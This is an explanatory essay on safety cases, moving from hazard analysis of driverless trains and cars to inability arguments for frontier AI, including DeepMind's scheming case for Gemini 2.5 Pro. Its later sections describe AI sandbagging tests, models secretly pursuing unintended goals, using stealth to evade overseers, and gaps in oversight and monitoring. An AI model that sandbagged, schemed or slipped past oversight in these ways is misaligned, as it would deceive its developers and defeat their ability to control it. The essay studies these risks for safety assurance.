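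The Board also found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. This comes closest to a hazard that nobody had listed, but the finding is about the design, and someone at Uber may have raised the danger without anyone acting on it. The Board named inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing causes. Uber had recognised the need for a safeguard against software mistakes and put a human operator behind the wheel, but she was looking at her phone, and the company did too little to check that its operators were watching the road.

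In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a collision from the side, so the car moved off again to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Cruise's engineers had clearly considered what the car should do after a collision, since the software could either keep it in place or move it out of traffic, but the software chose the wrong response. The accident does not show whether the engineers had ever listed the possibility of a person under the car. An STPA team that asked when the command to pull over could be dangerous would have a good chance of finding this possibility, but someone on the team would still have to think of it.

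Well-known accidents show that a complete list of hazards would not have been enough. A longer hazard log would not have saved the Nimrod's crew if the engineers had still rated the fire as improbable. These accidents are not a representative sample, however, so they cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs.

### What the rules require for unknown hazards

As Abrecht and colleagues explain, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A person walking along the track in daylight would be a known scenario, and a hazardous one if the detector often misses people there. Engineers cannot design specific measures against unknown hazardous scenarios, so the standard relies on validating the residual risk and on field monitoring, which also shows whether the engineers estimated that risk correctly.

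Driving is not enough to provide this validation for severe harm. Foreste and Viacava's limit for a technical failure is one fatal accident in ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that unknown scenarios cause fatal accidents no more often than that, the fleet of 100 trains in the earlier example would have to run for about 60 years without one. Engineers therefore have to add simulation and deliberate searches for difficult situations, both of which depend on what people have recorded or thought of.

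Field data can at least show how often something new still turns up. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple estimate in 1953:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all events seen

If trains have recorded 5,000 objects on the line and 25 types of object appeared only once, the chance that the next object is of an unfamiliar type is about 0.5%. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it depends on how finely engineers sort the objects. It does not show whether the new object will be dangerous. But a railway could track the figure monthly, and if it stopped falling, that would suggest the list of scenarios was still far from complete.

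Monitoring finds some hazards only after they have hurt someone. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software after the accident in San Francisco. Those changes protect later pedestrians, but a safety case has to justify the risk to people who encounter the system before such hazards are found and fixed.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also assess the risks from foreseeable misuse and those that emerge from data collected after the system goes on sale. A provider does not break this rule merely because its analysis left out an unforeseeable hazard that appears later. Disputes will be over what was foreseeable. For example, a company could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect pedestrians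 to cross roads away from crossings, because they do so every day.

An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties will not apply directly to a driverless train, because the Act leaves railways to their own EU legislation. But the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation.

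### Language models as analysts

People leave things out of hazard analyses partly because the analysis involves so much repetitive work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 control commands. Since each command can be unsafe in four ways and each of those can have four kinds of cause, a team may have to consider 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. A language model can draft such a list in minutes. It might also help reduce confirmation bias, since it has no stake in showing that the design is safe.

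Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of a system's controls and the losses and hazards that engineers had already defined. The model suggested unsafe commands and scenarios, 50 at a time. An engineer removed the wrong ones and added others. The researchers report a high degree of accuracy. They also summarise tests of older models, in which about half of the suggestions or fewer were correct, and one group found the results unreliable without human help.

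All these figures measure the share of the model's suggestions that are right. The completeness premise depends on recall, the share of real hazards that the model finds, and a model could score 100% on the first measure by suggesting only obvious hazards. The test system also came from the STPA handbook, which has been public since 2018, so the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Hong and colleagues say that their analysis of a trail-finding application revealed many hazards they would not have anticipated, but they had no incident records to check the list against.

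In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to make the search for hazards more complete. Their software creates a blank entry for every controller, every command and each of the four ways a command can be unsafe. The language model must fill in each entry or give a reason why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the software listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system.

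The software prevents the model from skipping a case, but only for the controllers in a diagram that the model drew itself. If the diagram leaves out the control-centre staff, the software creates no entries for them, and nobody considers what happens when they tell the train to ignore an object. The clinic teams missed the links to other services for the same reason.

Tetteh and colleagues also describe errors these tools can make, such as citing a safety standard that does not exist or writing a requirement too vague to test ("the system should be safe"). They report that one of their own early experiments appeared to show a jump in the coverage of certain hazards, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

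Engineers could ask several models for separate lists and use capture-recapture to estimate how many hazards all of them had missed, but matching the entries would be very difficult. Tetteh and colleagues compared two programs for matching the models' lists. The one that looked for shared words found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than the one that compared meanings. If two models each list 50 hazards and 40 are the same, the estimated total is 62.5. If the matching program finds only 20 of those 40, the estimate doubles to 125. The estimate could also be too low, because models trained on much the same texts are likely to overlook the same hazards, and their agreement would then make the list look more complete than it is.

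Results from GPT-4o are weak evidence about the models available in late 2026. Tetteh and colleagues had their software analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles it recovered. It recovered 26 with a strong pair of models and 15 with a weaker pair. Researchers could learn more by giving a current model the design of a real system, asking it for the hazards, and comparing its list with the incidents that followed. They would have to use incidents first published after the model's training ended, because otherwise its training data might include the accident, much as the Finnish analysts already knew how theirs had happened.

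## Whether a sound component makes a safe system

A team that has resolved every concern in its catalogue knows that the train's neural networks meet their requirements, but it does not yet know whether those requirements, together with the rest of the train, keep people from harm. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that resolving the concerns mainly strengthens confidence in the assurance process, and that other measures are needed to show how likely the train is to cause harm.

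On one slide, Zeller compares a train's safety requirements with the metrics and thresholds that machine learning engineers use, and asks, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" No standard has an accepted method for matching the two, so engineers have to show for each system that the metrics and thresholds match the safety requirements. Zeller and Schnitzer add that it may not be possible to determine clearly how some concerns affect the safety of the whole system.

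### A sound detector on an unsafe train

The train must detect at least 99% of people on the track, but Schnitzer and colleagues score its track detector by the average overlap between its mask and the correct one. They chose this measure because recall would need a separate calculation for every pixel. The measure suits the network, but no formula converts average overlap into the share of people for whom the train stops in time.

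One reason is that the score is calculated from pixels, while the danger zone around the track is measured in metres. With the narrow lens from the earlier example (4,000 pixels across 20 degrees), one pixel spans about a quarter of a centimetre at 30 metres and about 5 centimetres at 600 metres, where braking has to begin. If the detector marks the rails 40 pixels too far to the left, the error is about 10 centimetres at 30 metres and about 2 metres at 600 metres. A 2-metre error can make the system place a person who is on the track outside the danger zone, yet it barely lowers the score, because distant track covers so few pixels.

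The score also doesn't measure how long the network takes to make a prediction. Engineers usually calculate the score from stored images, but Abrecht and colleagues point out that a late prediction can be as harmful as a false one. Suppose a person comes into view 620 metres ahead of a train travelling at 100 km/h. With the brakes and two-second reaction time used earlier, the train stops after about 606 metres. If the network needs one more second on the train's computer, the train is still moving at about 16 km/h when it reaches the person, even if every mask is perfect. The project's catalogue includes a test of computing time on the real hardware, but engineers need the braking distance to decide what time is acceptable.

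A vehicle can also be dangerous when every part does what its engineers specified. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, and gives potholes as an example. Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for faults in electronics and software, engineers start from a description of the intended function and look for departures from it. If that description doesn't include slowing down for bad road surfaces, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the engineers derive no safety requirement for it.

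### An open concern on a safe train

A system can also be safe when one of its components is weak. The BMW system works only up to 60 km/h, so its engineers never had to show that it can detect obstacles at motorway speeds. A train with a poor long-range detector could likewise be safe at 30 km/h. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists restricted operating conditions, different types of sensor and redundancy as ways to change a system so that its AI component has an achievable task.

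*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a 2020 paper on automated vehicles, takes this reasoning further and argues that a sensing error with no effect on safe driving should not count as a failure. This standard is too lenient for a safety case, because an error that lidar makes harmless becomes dangerous when the lidar fails. Engineers still need a record of the error and of whatever makes it harmless.

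A simple device can sometimes protect people from failures in a complicated one. Skoglund and colleagues studied a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. They therefore add a monitor without AI, which uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. If the monitor can handle every way the network might fail, concerns about the network can remain open without putting passengers at risk. In their design, the monitor covers only some of these failures, so the network still has safety requirements of its own.

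Such a monitor is hard to build for the train. A thermometer can detect an overheating battery, but detecting a person 600 metres away would require a second perception system. Werling and colleagues make a related point about cars. A limit on steering force protects against extreme errors by a lane-keeping system, and the driver can correct moderate ones. Without a driver, much more depends on perception. Engineers therefore use several detectors, so that some can detect what others miss.

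### Two detectors that each miss 10% of people

Take a train that brakes if either of two detectors reports a person. It fails to react only if both miss the same person. If each detector misses a share p of people, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same people. With p = 10% and independent misses, both detectors miss 1% of people, which just meets the train's target. With a correlation of 0.2, the share is

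0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.028

or 2.8%. Among the people whom one detector misses, the other now misses 28% instead of 10%. To get back to 1% at this correlation, each detector could miss only about 4.3% of people.

The failure rate also depends on how the train combines the detectors' reports. If it braked only when both detectors reported a person, which would reduce false alarms, it would fail to react to 19% of people even if the detectors' misses were independent. The same two detectors can therefore give a failure rate of 1% or 19%, and testing either one alone would not be enough to tell which.

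Shared weather alone can produce a correlation of 0.2 between the detectors' misses. In the following invented figures, one encounter in ten happens in fog, and the detectors' misses are independent within each kind of weather.

| Weather | Encounters | Missed by each detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Clear | 900 | 50 | about 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | about 28 |

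Nearly all the joint misses happen in fog. If the train slowed down in fog until each detector did as well as in clear weather, only about 3 people in 1,000 would be missed by both. The train would then meet its target without any change to the detectors.

Shared training data has the same effect. If the developers train both networks on recordings without crouching people, both are likely to miss crouching people in any weather. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, measured such correlations on simple tasks. Pairs of small networks classified handwritten letters or small photographs. In another experiment, five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle. The last column below applies the formula to the measured correlations.

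| Networks | Correlation between errors | Missed by both if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | 0.71 to 0.74 | 7.4% to 7.7% |
| Separate training data | 0.57 to 0.66 | 6.1% to 6.9% |
| Different views of the same object | about 0.25 | about 3% |

Giving the two networks different architectures or starting values had almost no effect. The researchers also trained five networks to make different errors. With the strongest setting, the average correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.43, but one network's accuracy fell from 92% to 39%. They warn that these results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another much more than two views of a digit do. The figures are therefore not an estimate of the correlation on a real train, but they are a reason to measure it.

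### Whether engineers can show that misses are independent

Redundancy is attractive partly because it can reduce testing. In an illustrative example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses the pedestrian zero times, the second once and the third twice. Allowing for the small sample, the engineers estimate failure rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, the car fails about once in 90,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as many.

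Most of this saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the sensors are of different types (a camera, a lidar and a radar). A correlation of only 0.01 between the two weaker sensors would roughly triple the car's failure rate. The 1,000 encounters would be too few to reveal this correlation, because even with it, those two sensors would miss the same pedestrian only about once in 33,000 encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues similarly calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

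This problem is easier for the train because its target is much less strict. Engineers can run the earlier test of 299 encounters on the complete system. They don't need to know the correlation, because a joint miss would show up as a system failure. But if they stage all 299 encounters in clear weather, they learn nothing about joint misses in fog.

### The train's detectors and what they share

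The train in the German project has more than two detectors. Zeller's diagram of its architecture shows lidar, a camera, satellite positioning and map data as inputs. Three detectors look for objects:

- an object detector without AI;
- an AI-based object detector;
- an AI-based detector for pedestrians and large objects.

Positioning and the map help locate the train. After the fusion stage, another stage decides which objects are obstacles. The engineers chose different sensors, and methods with and without AI, to make the paths through the system dissimilar.

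This mixture protects against some shared causes of failure better than others. A detector without AI has no training data, so wrong labels cannot affect it. If it uses lidar, however, dirt on the sensor can affect both it and any network that uses the same lidar. Three object detectors do not help if the system finds a person but puts the track in the wrong place. Every detection also passes through the fusion stage, so a serious error there could cancel the benefit of all three.

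Range also matters. Suppose the camera can detect people at 600 metres but the lidar only at 250. To stop in time from 100 km/h, the train has to start braking while only the camera can detect the person. With the same brakes and reaction time as before, the two sensors can back each other up in time only at speeds up to about 62 km/h.

A catalogue of concerns can help engineers look for causes that detectors share. They can ask whether a concern could affect several networks at once, as well as whether it affects each one. Asking this about entries from the train's list might lead to the following checks.

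| Concern | Possible shared cause | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient representation | All training recordings come from the same few journeys | Record separate journeys for each detector |
| Inaccurate labels | Annotators label the camera images and copy the labels to the lidar data | Label a sample of the lidar data separately |
| Problems with synthetic data | One simulator produces both kinds of data | Compare each kind with real recordings |
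| AI-related hardware issues | All networks run on one computer | Test them together under full load |

The catalogue can be used this way even when some concerns are present. Knowing that two detectors have different weaknesses can be more useful than knowing that each has only small ones.

A list of AI concerns will not reveal every shared cause of failure, since some lie in the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults in cameras, lidar and radar by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. A knock that shifts a bracket holding both the camera and the lidar would be a calibration fault. Public datasets of difficult driving conditions concentrate on weather, so developers who rely on them see few calibration faults. Possenti and colleagues have released software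 that adds 94 kinds of fault to recordings, at four levels of severity. Engineers could use it to degrade two sensors together and count how often both detectors miss the same person.

They also point out that combining sensors can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. In the example with independent misses, if one detector failed, the share of missed people would rise from 1% to 10%, but the train might run normally for months because it so rarely meets anyone. A monitor therefore has to check each detector as well as the combined result.

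### ISO/PAS 8800 and the link to the vehicle

Engineers who build AI into road vehicles have had a specification for this step, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 to AI, along with ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise without a fault. As Skoglund and colleagues describe it, engineers start with the safety requirements for a function of the whole vehicle, divide them among its parts, and assign some to the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its trained models. ISO 26262 still applies to everything else, including conventional software that prepares the models' inputs.

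The allocated requirements are only one source of requirements for the AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the others:

- the functional requirements;
- the definition of the possible inputs;
- desired safety properties of AI;
- safety analyses of the AI system;
- insufficiencies that people discover while the vehicle is in use.

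The list can include both a hazard analysis and a catalogue of concerns. Developers also have to report problems to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. If developers cannot find suitable data, or cannot show that a network works in new conditions, those engineers have to reconsider the vehicle's design or requirements. On a train, they might add a sensor or lower the speed limit.

In the battery study, Skoglund and colleagues pay particular attention to faults that cause low estimates of the charge, because the most severe hazard comes from estimating it too low. In an average error, an estimate 5 percentage points too low would count the same as one 5 points too high.

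Zeller and Schnitzer criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for not specifying AI safety requirements that a system must fulfil. A company that follows the whole process must still decide for itself how many people a detector may miss. But a specification for every road vehicle could hardly set the same limit for a parking assistant and a motorway pilot, and the Siemens method also leaves the team to set its thresholds.

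Werling and colleagues raise a more serious problem. In their reading, users of ISO/PAS 8800 must already have followed the two older standards to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its components. Yet ISO 21448 is vague about how to do this for a car that drives without constant human supervision. As a result, none of the documents clearly explains the hardest part of relating component error rates to the safety of the vehicle.

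Simulation filled this gap for the BMW system. Engineers identify dangerous scenarios, estimate from data how often each occurs and how often each component fails in it, and simulate many variations to calculate the risk of injury. They then vary the inputs to see which ones affect the risk most. A similar simulation for the train could show whether two more points of overlap in the track detector affect the risk as much as 50 more metres of range. Railway engineers would have to develop it themselves, because ISO/PAS 8800 covers only road vehicles.

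### Safety upstream and downstream

General-purpose AI further separates the component from the system, because a model's developers may not know what others will build with it. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "upstream" safety, in which developers test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, from "downstream" safety, in which engineers look for hazards in the particular setting where a system is used. For example, a humanoid robot that handles frail people in a care home needs a limit on its force, while in a factory the same robot's most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

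McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily assess a component for every possible use. One of them advised on an electric motor that manufacturers could fit to each wheel, to the rear axle, or in other combinations. Analysing all the arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Upstream researchers can still pass on what they know about general ways models go wrong, such as doing worse on data unlike their training data. McDermid and colleagues suggest turning this knowledge into prompts for a downstream hazard analysis. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since the car has to be closer to detect a smaller sign. A catalogue of AI concerns could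 help the train's engineers in the same way. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative for general-purpose models and report no trial of it.

Lessons from downstream also apply upstream, especially the need to look for common causes of failure. Two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, and two adapted from the same general-purpose model may inherit the same flaw. The train project's method for flagging unfamiliar objects, PROWL, uses a general-purpose vision model. If developers also built the pedestrian detector on that model, the detector and PROWL, its monitor, might both miss the same person.

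Assessors also need to know the setting in which a model will be used before they can judge the risk from an upstream test result. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time in some evaluations, while conventional safety targets can be one dangerous failure in a million operations or fewer. Whether such a success rate is acceptable depends on what the model is connected to and what other protections stand between its output and a person.

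## Arguing that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability

Developers of general-purpose models cannot foresee every setting in which people will use them, so they have mostly argued about the models themselves. They list the abilities a model would need to cause a disaster, test for each one, and conclude that a model without them cannot cause it. Researchers call this an inability argument. It is the form that the concern-led argument takes for frontier AI, with dangerous abilities in the catalogue instead of wrong labels or fog:

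1. The model could cause severe harm only by using an ability on the list. (Completeness premise)
2. For each ability on the list, tests show that the model falls short of the level at which the ability becomes dangerous.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) base their *Safety case template for frontier AI* on inability because they consider it the simplest kind of argument and the one that researchers understand best. They contrast it with control arguments, in which the model could do the harm but safeguards prevent it, and trustworthiness arguments, in which the model could do the harm but consistently behaves well. If developers can show that a model is incapable of the harm, they do not have to prove that it has good intentions. Proving that is difficult because a model may behave well in every test either because it has no harmful goals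 or because it has recognised the tests, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a case of this kind in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, built around "red lines", levels of ability that a model must not cross. They say they are not claiming that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems.

### From a cyberattack to a test score

Goemans and colleagues work out this argument in detail for cyberattacks. They start with a claim about the world and replace it step by step with claims that tests can support.

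1. *Objective.* The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. *Risk models.* Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the model to attack critical infrastructure. The risk is that the model makes this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.
3. *Proxy tasks.* Testers cannot let the model attack real infrastructure, so they choose tasks that stand in for the ability. They also set the score that would correspond to an apprentice's skill.
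4. *Evaluation.* The model attempts the tasks, alone or with a person, and stays below that score.

Developers need to test at least the risk models that require the least skill. If an AI model cannot help with these, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Each step needs a supporting claim that nothing important was left out. The risk models must cover the attacks that matter, the tasks must resemble the real work, and the testers must have brought out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues write these claims into the template. They would support some with expert opinion or outside review, and they leave others as assumptions without evidence. The argument therefore relies on the completeness premise at several levels, whereas the train's engineers had to defend it mainly for one list.

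The template lists two reasons a test can understate a model's ability. The testers may not have tried hard enough, for example by giving the model fewer tools than a real attacker would. Or the model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely for the models of 2024. But if sandbagging is possible, the argument is no longer independent of the model's intentions, because a low score is evidence of inability only if the model was trying.

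They do not use an inability argument for new kinds of attack, since nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined. Instead, the developer would watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. They raise two doubts about this plan: the harm could come faster than the response, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model, because others have copies.

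Goemans and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their template that developers often cannot say whether they have found every relevant risk model or how many kinds of evaluation are enough. They suggest that this uncertainty may be the core challenge for frontier safety cases.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument concerns the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company and relies on the model's limits in two abilities: stealth, which is acting without overseers noticing, and situational awareness, which is knowing what it is and what surroundings it is working in.

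1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the structure has a built-in reserve. If the model needs both abilities, the developer can be wrong about one and the conclusion still holds. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. The probability that it lacks at least one is

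1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%

If either ability alone were enough to cause severe harm, the developer would have to be right about both, and the probability would fall to

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

If harm were possible with neither ability, the tests could not rule it out, however badly the model did on them. (If one flaw in the testing would make both judgements wrong, the first two figures are both 90%.) The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, which is about how harm happens and which no test of the model can confirm.

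*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They applied Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create. They worked mainly from published documents, though DeepMind clarified the intended top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft.

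The reviewers found much to praise. The top-level claim is clear and avoids the harder problem of proving that the model is aligned. DeepMind set out its argument openly and in enough detail for the reviewers to criticise it closely. It also designed thoughtful evaluations, released them for others to use, and listed some doubts about its own case, which few developers had done so explicitly.

### Routes to harm that need neither ability

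The reviewers drew up their own list of ways a model used inside Google could cause severe harm, then asked which abilities each one required. For some, they judged stealth and situational awareness helpful but not necessary. For example, an employee might give a well-intentioned model far more access than its task needs, and an ordinary error could then spread through important systems. Staff might also hand over so much work to such a model that nobody understands the systems well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

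They also looked for past cases of severe harm that took no covert skill to cause. In two such cases, a single software change passed through the ordinary controls. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

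Only the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe on the reviewers' own definition, which starts at $1 billion in losses. Both events were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its case is about scheming and that other measures deal with accidents. But DeepMind would then be defending a narrower claim than its top-level one, which is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers took this broad wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind.

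The accidents are also relevant to scheming. DeepMind reasoned that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. If changes that do billions of dollars of damage sometimes get through ordinary oversight, a model may need less stealth than DeepMind assumed. The reviewers found only a short analogy supporting DeepMind's premise about employees, with no worked examples or formal threat model.

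This premise also means that the case is not purely an inability argument. Whether a given level of stealth is dangerous depends on how good the oversight is, and a claim about oversight belongs to a control argument. If a team relaxed its reviews, the model would become more dangerous even though its test scores stayed the same.

### The missing description of the system

A train's safety case begins with a description of the train and the line it runs on. The reviewers could not find an equivalent description for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind did not specify whether the claim covered only the model or also the software, memory and tools around it. It also did not say who would use the model. "Internal deployment" could mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people rely on.

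The reviewers therefore wrote their own description of the system, with eleven components. These include the people who assign tasks and approve results, the model's memory, its access to tools, and the monitors. By their account, DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of the eleven, the language model itself. The other ten can change what the model is able to do. For example, if the surrounding software gives the model information about where it is working, the combined system has more situational awareness than the model showed in the tests.

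DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined in the safety case. In another 2025 paper, its researchers described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and said that society should set the threshold. The reviewers replied that a developer must still state what its own case covers, because nobody can check a claim about an undefined property. To continue their review, they defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

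The case did not come with the kind of hazard analysis that a railway assessor would expect. DeepMind described the threats of code sabotage, research sabotage and decision sabotage in prose. It published no log of hazards with their causes and severity, no target for how far to reduce each risk, and no argument that these three threats were the only important ones. Such documents may exist inside the company, but the reviewers did not have them and so could not determine how strong the evidence needed to be.

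The reviewers judged that the tests moderately support the conclusion that the model lacks the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the more important conclusion that it lacks them in real use. DeepMind had noted that the tasks might be too specific and that its comparisons with humans involved few people. The reviewers also tried to quantify the strength of the evidence, using measures like the ratio of pass rates in the fog example. They did not report the results because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

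Tests alone could hardly have satisfied them anyway. They note that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems capable of severe harm. Showing this by testing would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, by the same calculation that gave 299 encounters for the train's 1% target.

Whether these faults count against DeepMind depends on the purpose of its safety case. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a decision to deploy a system, but they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, so their review is likely to list faults rather than give a balanced verdict. Some of the faults concern the rules of the notation and would matter little to a decision-maker. The routes to harm that bypass the tested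 abilities are more serious, since they contradict the completeness premise. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

### How the argument expires

The train's engineers try to show that a detector is good enough, so further progress makes their argument easier. The developer of a frontier model has to show that the model is not good enough at certain things, while its own staff work to make the next one better. The reviewers point out that the dangerous abilities overlap with useful ones. A model that understands its situation can do more work unaided, and a model that understands what people believe is better at conversation. An inability argument therefore holds only for a limited time, and the developer's ordinary work shortens that time.

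DeepMind's answer is to test at intervals and to set an alert threshold below the dangerous level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the dangerous level either. The gap between the two levels must be large enough to cover the progress in between:

gap ≥ rate of progress × time between tests

Suppose test scores rise by three points a month and the developer tests every four months. The alert threshold must then be at least 12 points below the dangerous level. If scores rise twice as fast, the developer must widen the gap to 24 points or test every two months. The rule fails if ability jumps suddenly. DeepMind limited its scheming case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers object that it did not tie this period to any measurable sign that the case had stopped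 holding.

The argument can also stop holding without the release of a new model. Goemans and colleagues note that better tools, software and additional training can dramatically raise a model's performance on a task. A score from the day of release may be out of date a few months later, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

Developers have already been unable to complete this argument. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed it. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. As with the four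 open concerns on the train, nobody had shown that these abilities were present or could show that they were absent.

In November 2026 Anthropic went further for a different ability. One threshold in its safety policy is met when AI does enough of the research to double the rate at which AI models' abilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, stated that the company "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

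However, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, states that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. An inability argument for Mythos 5.2 might therefore still have held when Anthropic stopped relying on such arguments for future models.

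An independent monitoring group also found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Faster development shortens the time for which every other inability argument holds, because each one depends on how far a model can advance between tests.

Once a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, it has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model is trustworthy. Both arguments require evidence that the inability argument did not, so a developer that waits until that point to collect this evidence will have little time.

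### How safety engineers would rebuild these cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most frontier safety cases present a system as safe because the developer found no problems with it at release. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it did not crash during testing, although test flights are part of the evidence.

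They would start with the events that can cause harm. For each event, the developer first tries to eliminate the hazard, then reduces its probability or severity, and finally records the remaining risk and names someone responsible for accepting it. In their worked example, the top-level claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated setting. Under that claim are two hazardous events, and the developer must show sufficient controls for each at three stages.

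| Stage | Output that helps with weapons of mass destruction | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Filter the training data; train the model not to give such answers | Train for reasoning that reflects how the model really decides; examine its internal workings |
| Deployment | Add rules and oversight; verify who is using the model | Have another model oversee it |
| After deployment | Monitor outputs for dangerous content | Monitor for reasoning that does not match behaviour |

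If the model turns out to know more about pathogens than expected, a developer with this case loses the inability argument but can still point to the checks on users and the monitoring. The example is only a sketch, however. Feakins and colleagues have written "X%" where results should appear, and nobody has shown that these controls together are strong enough.

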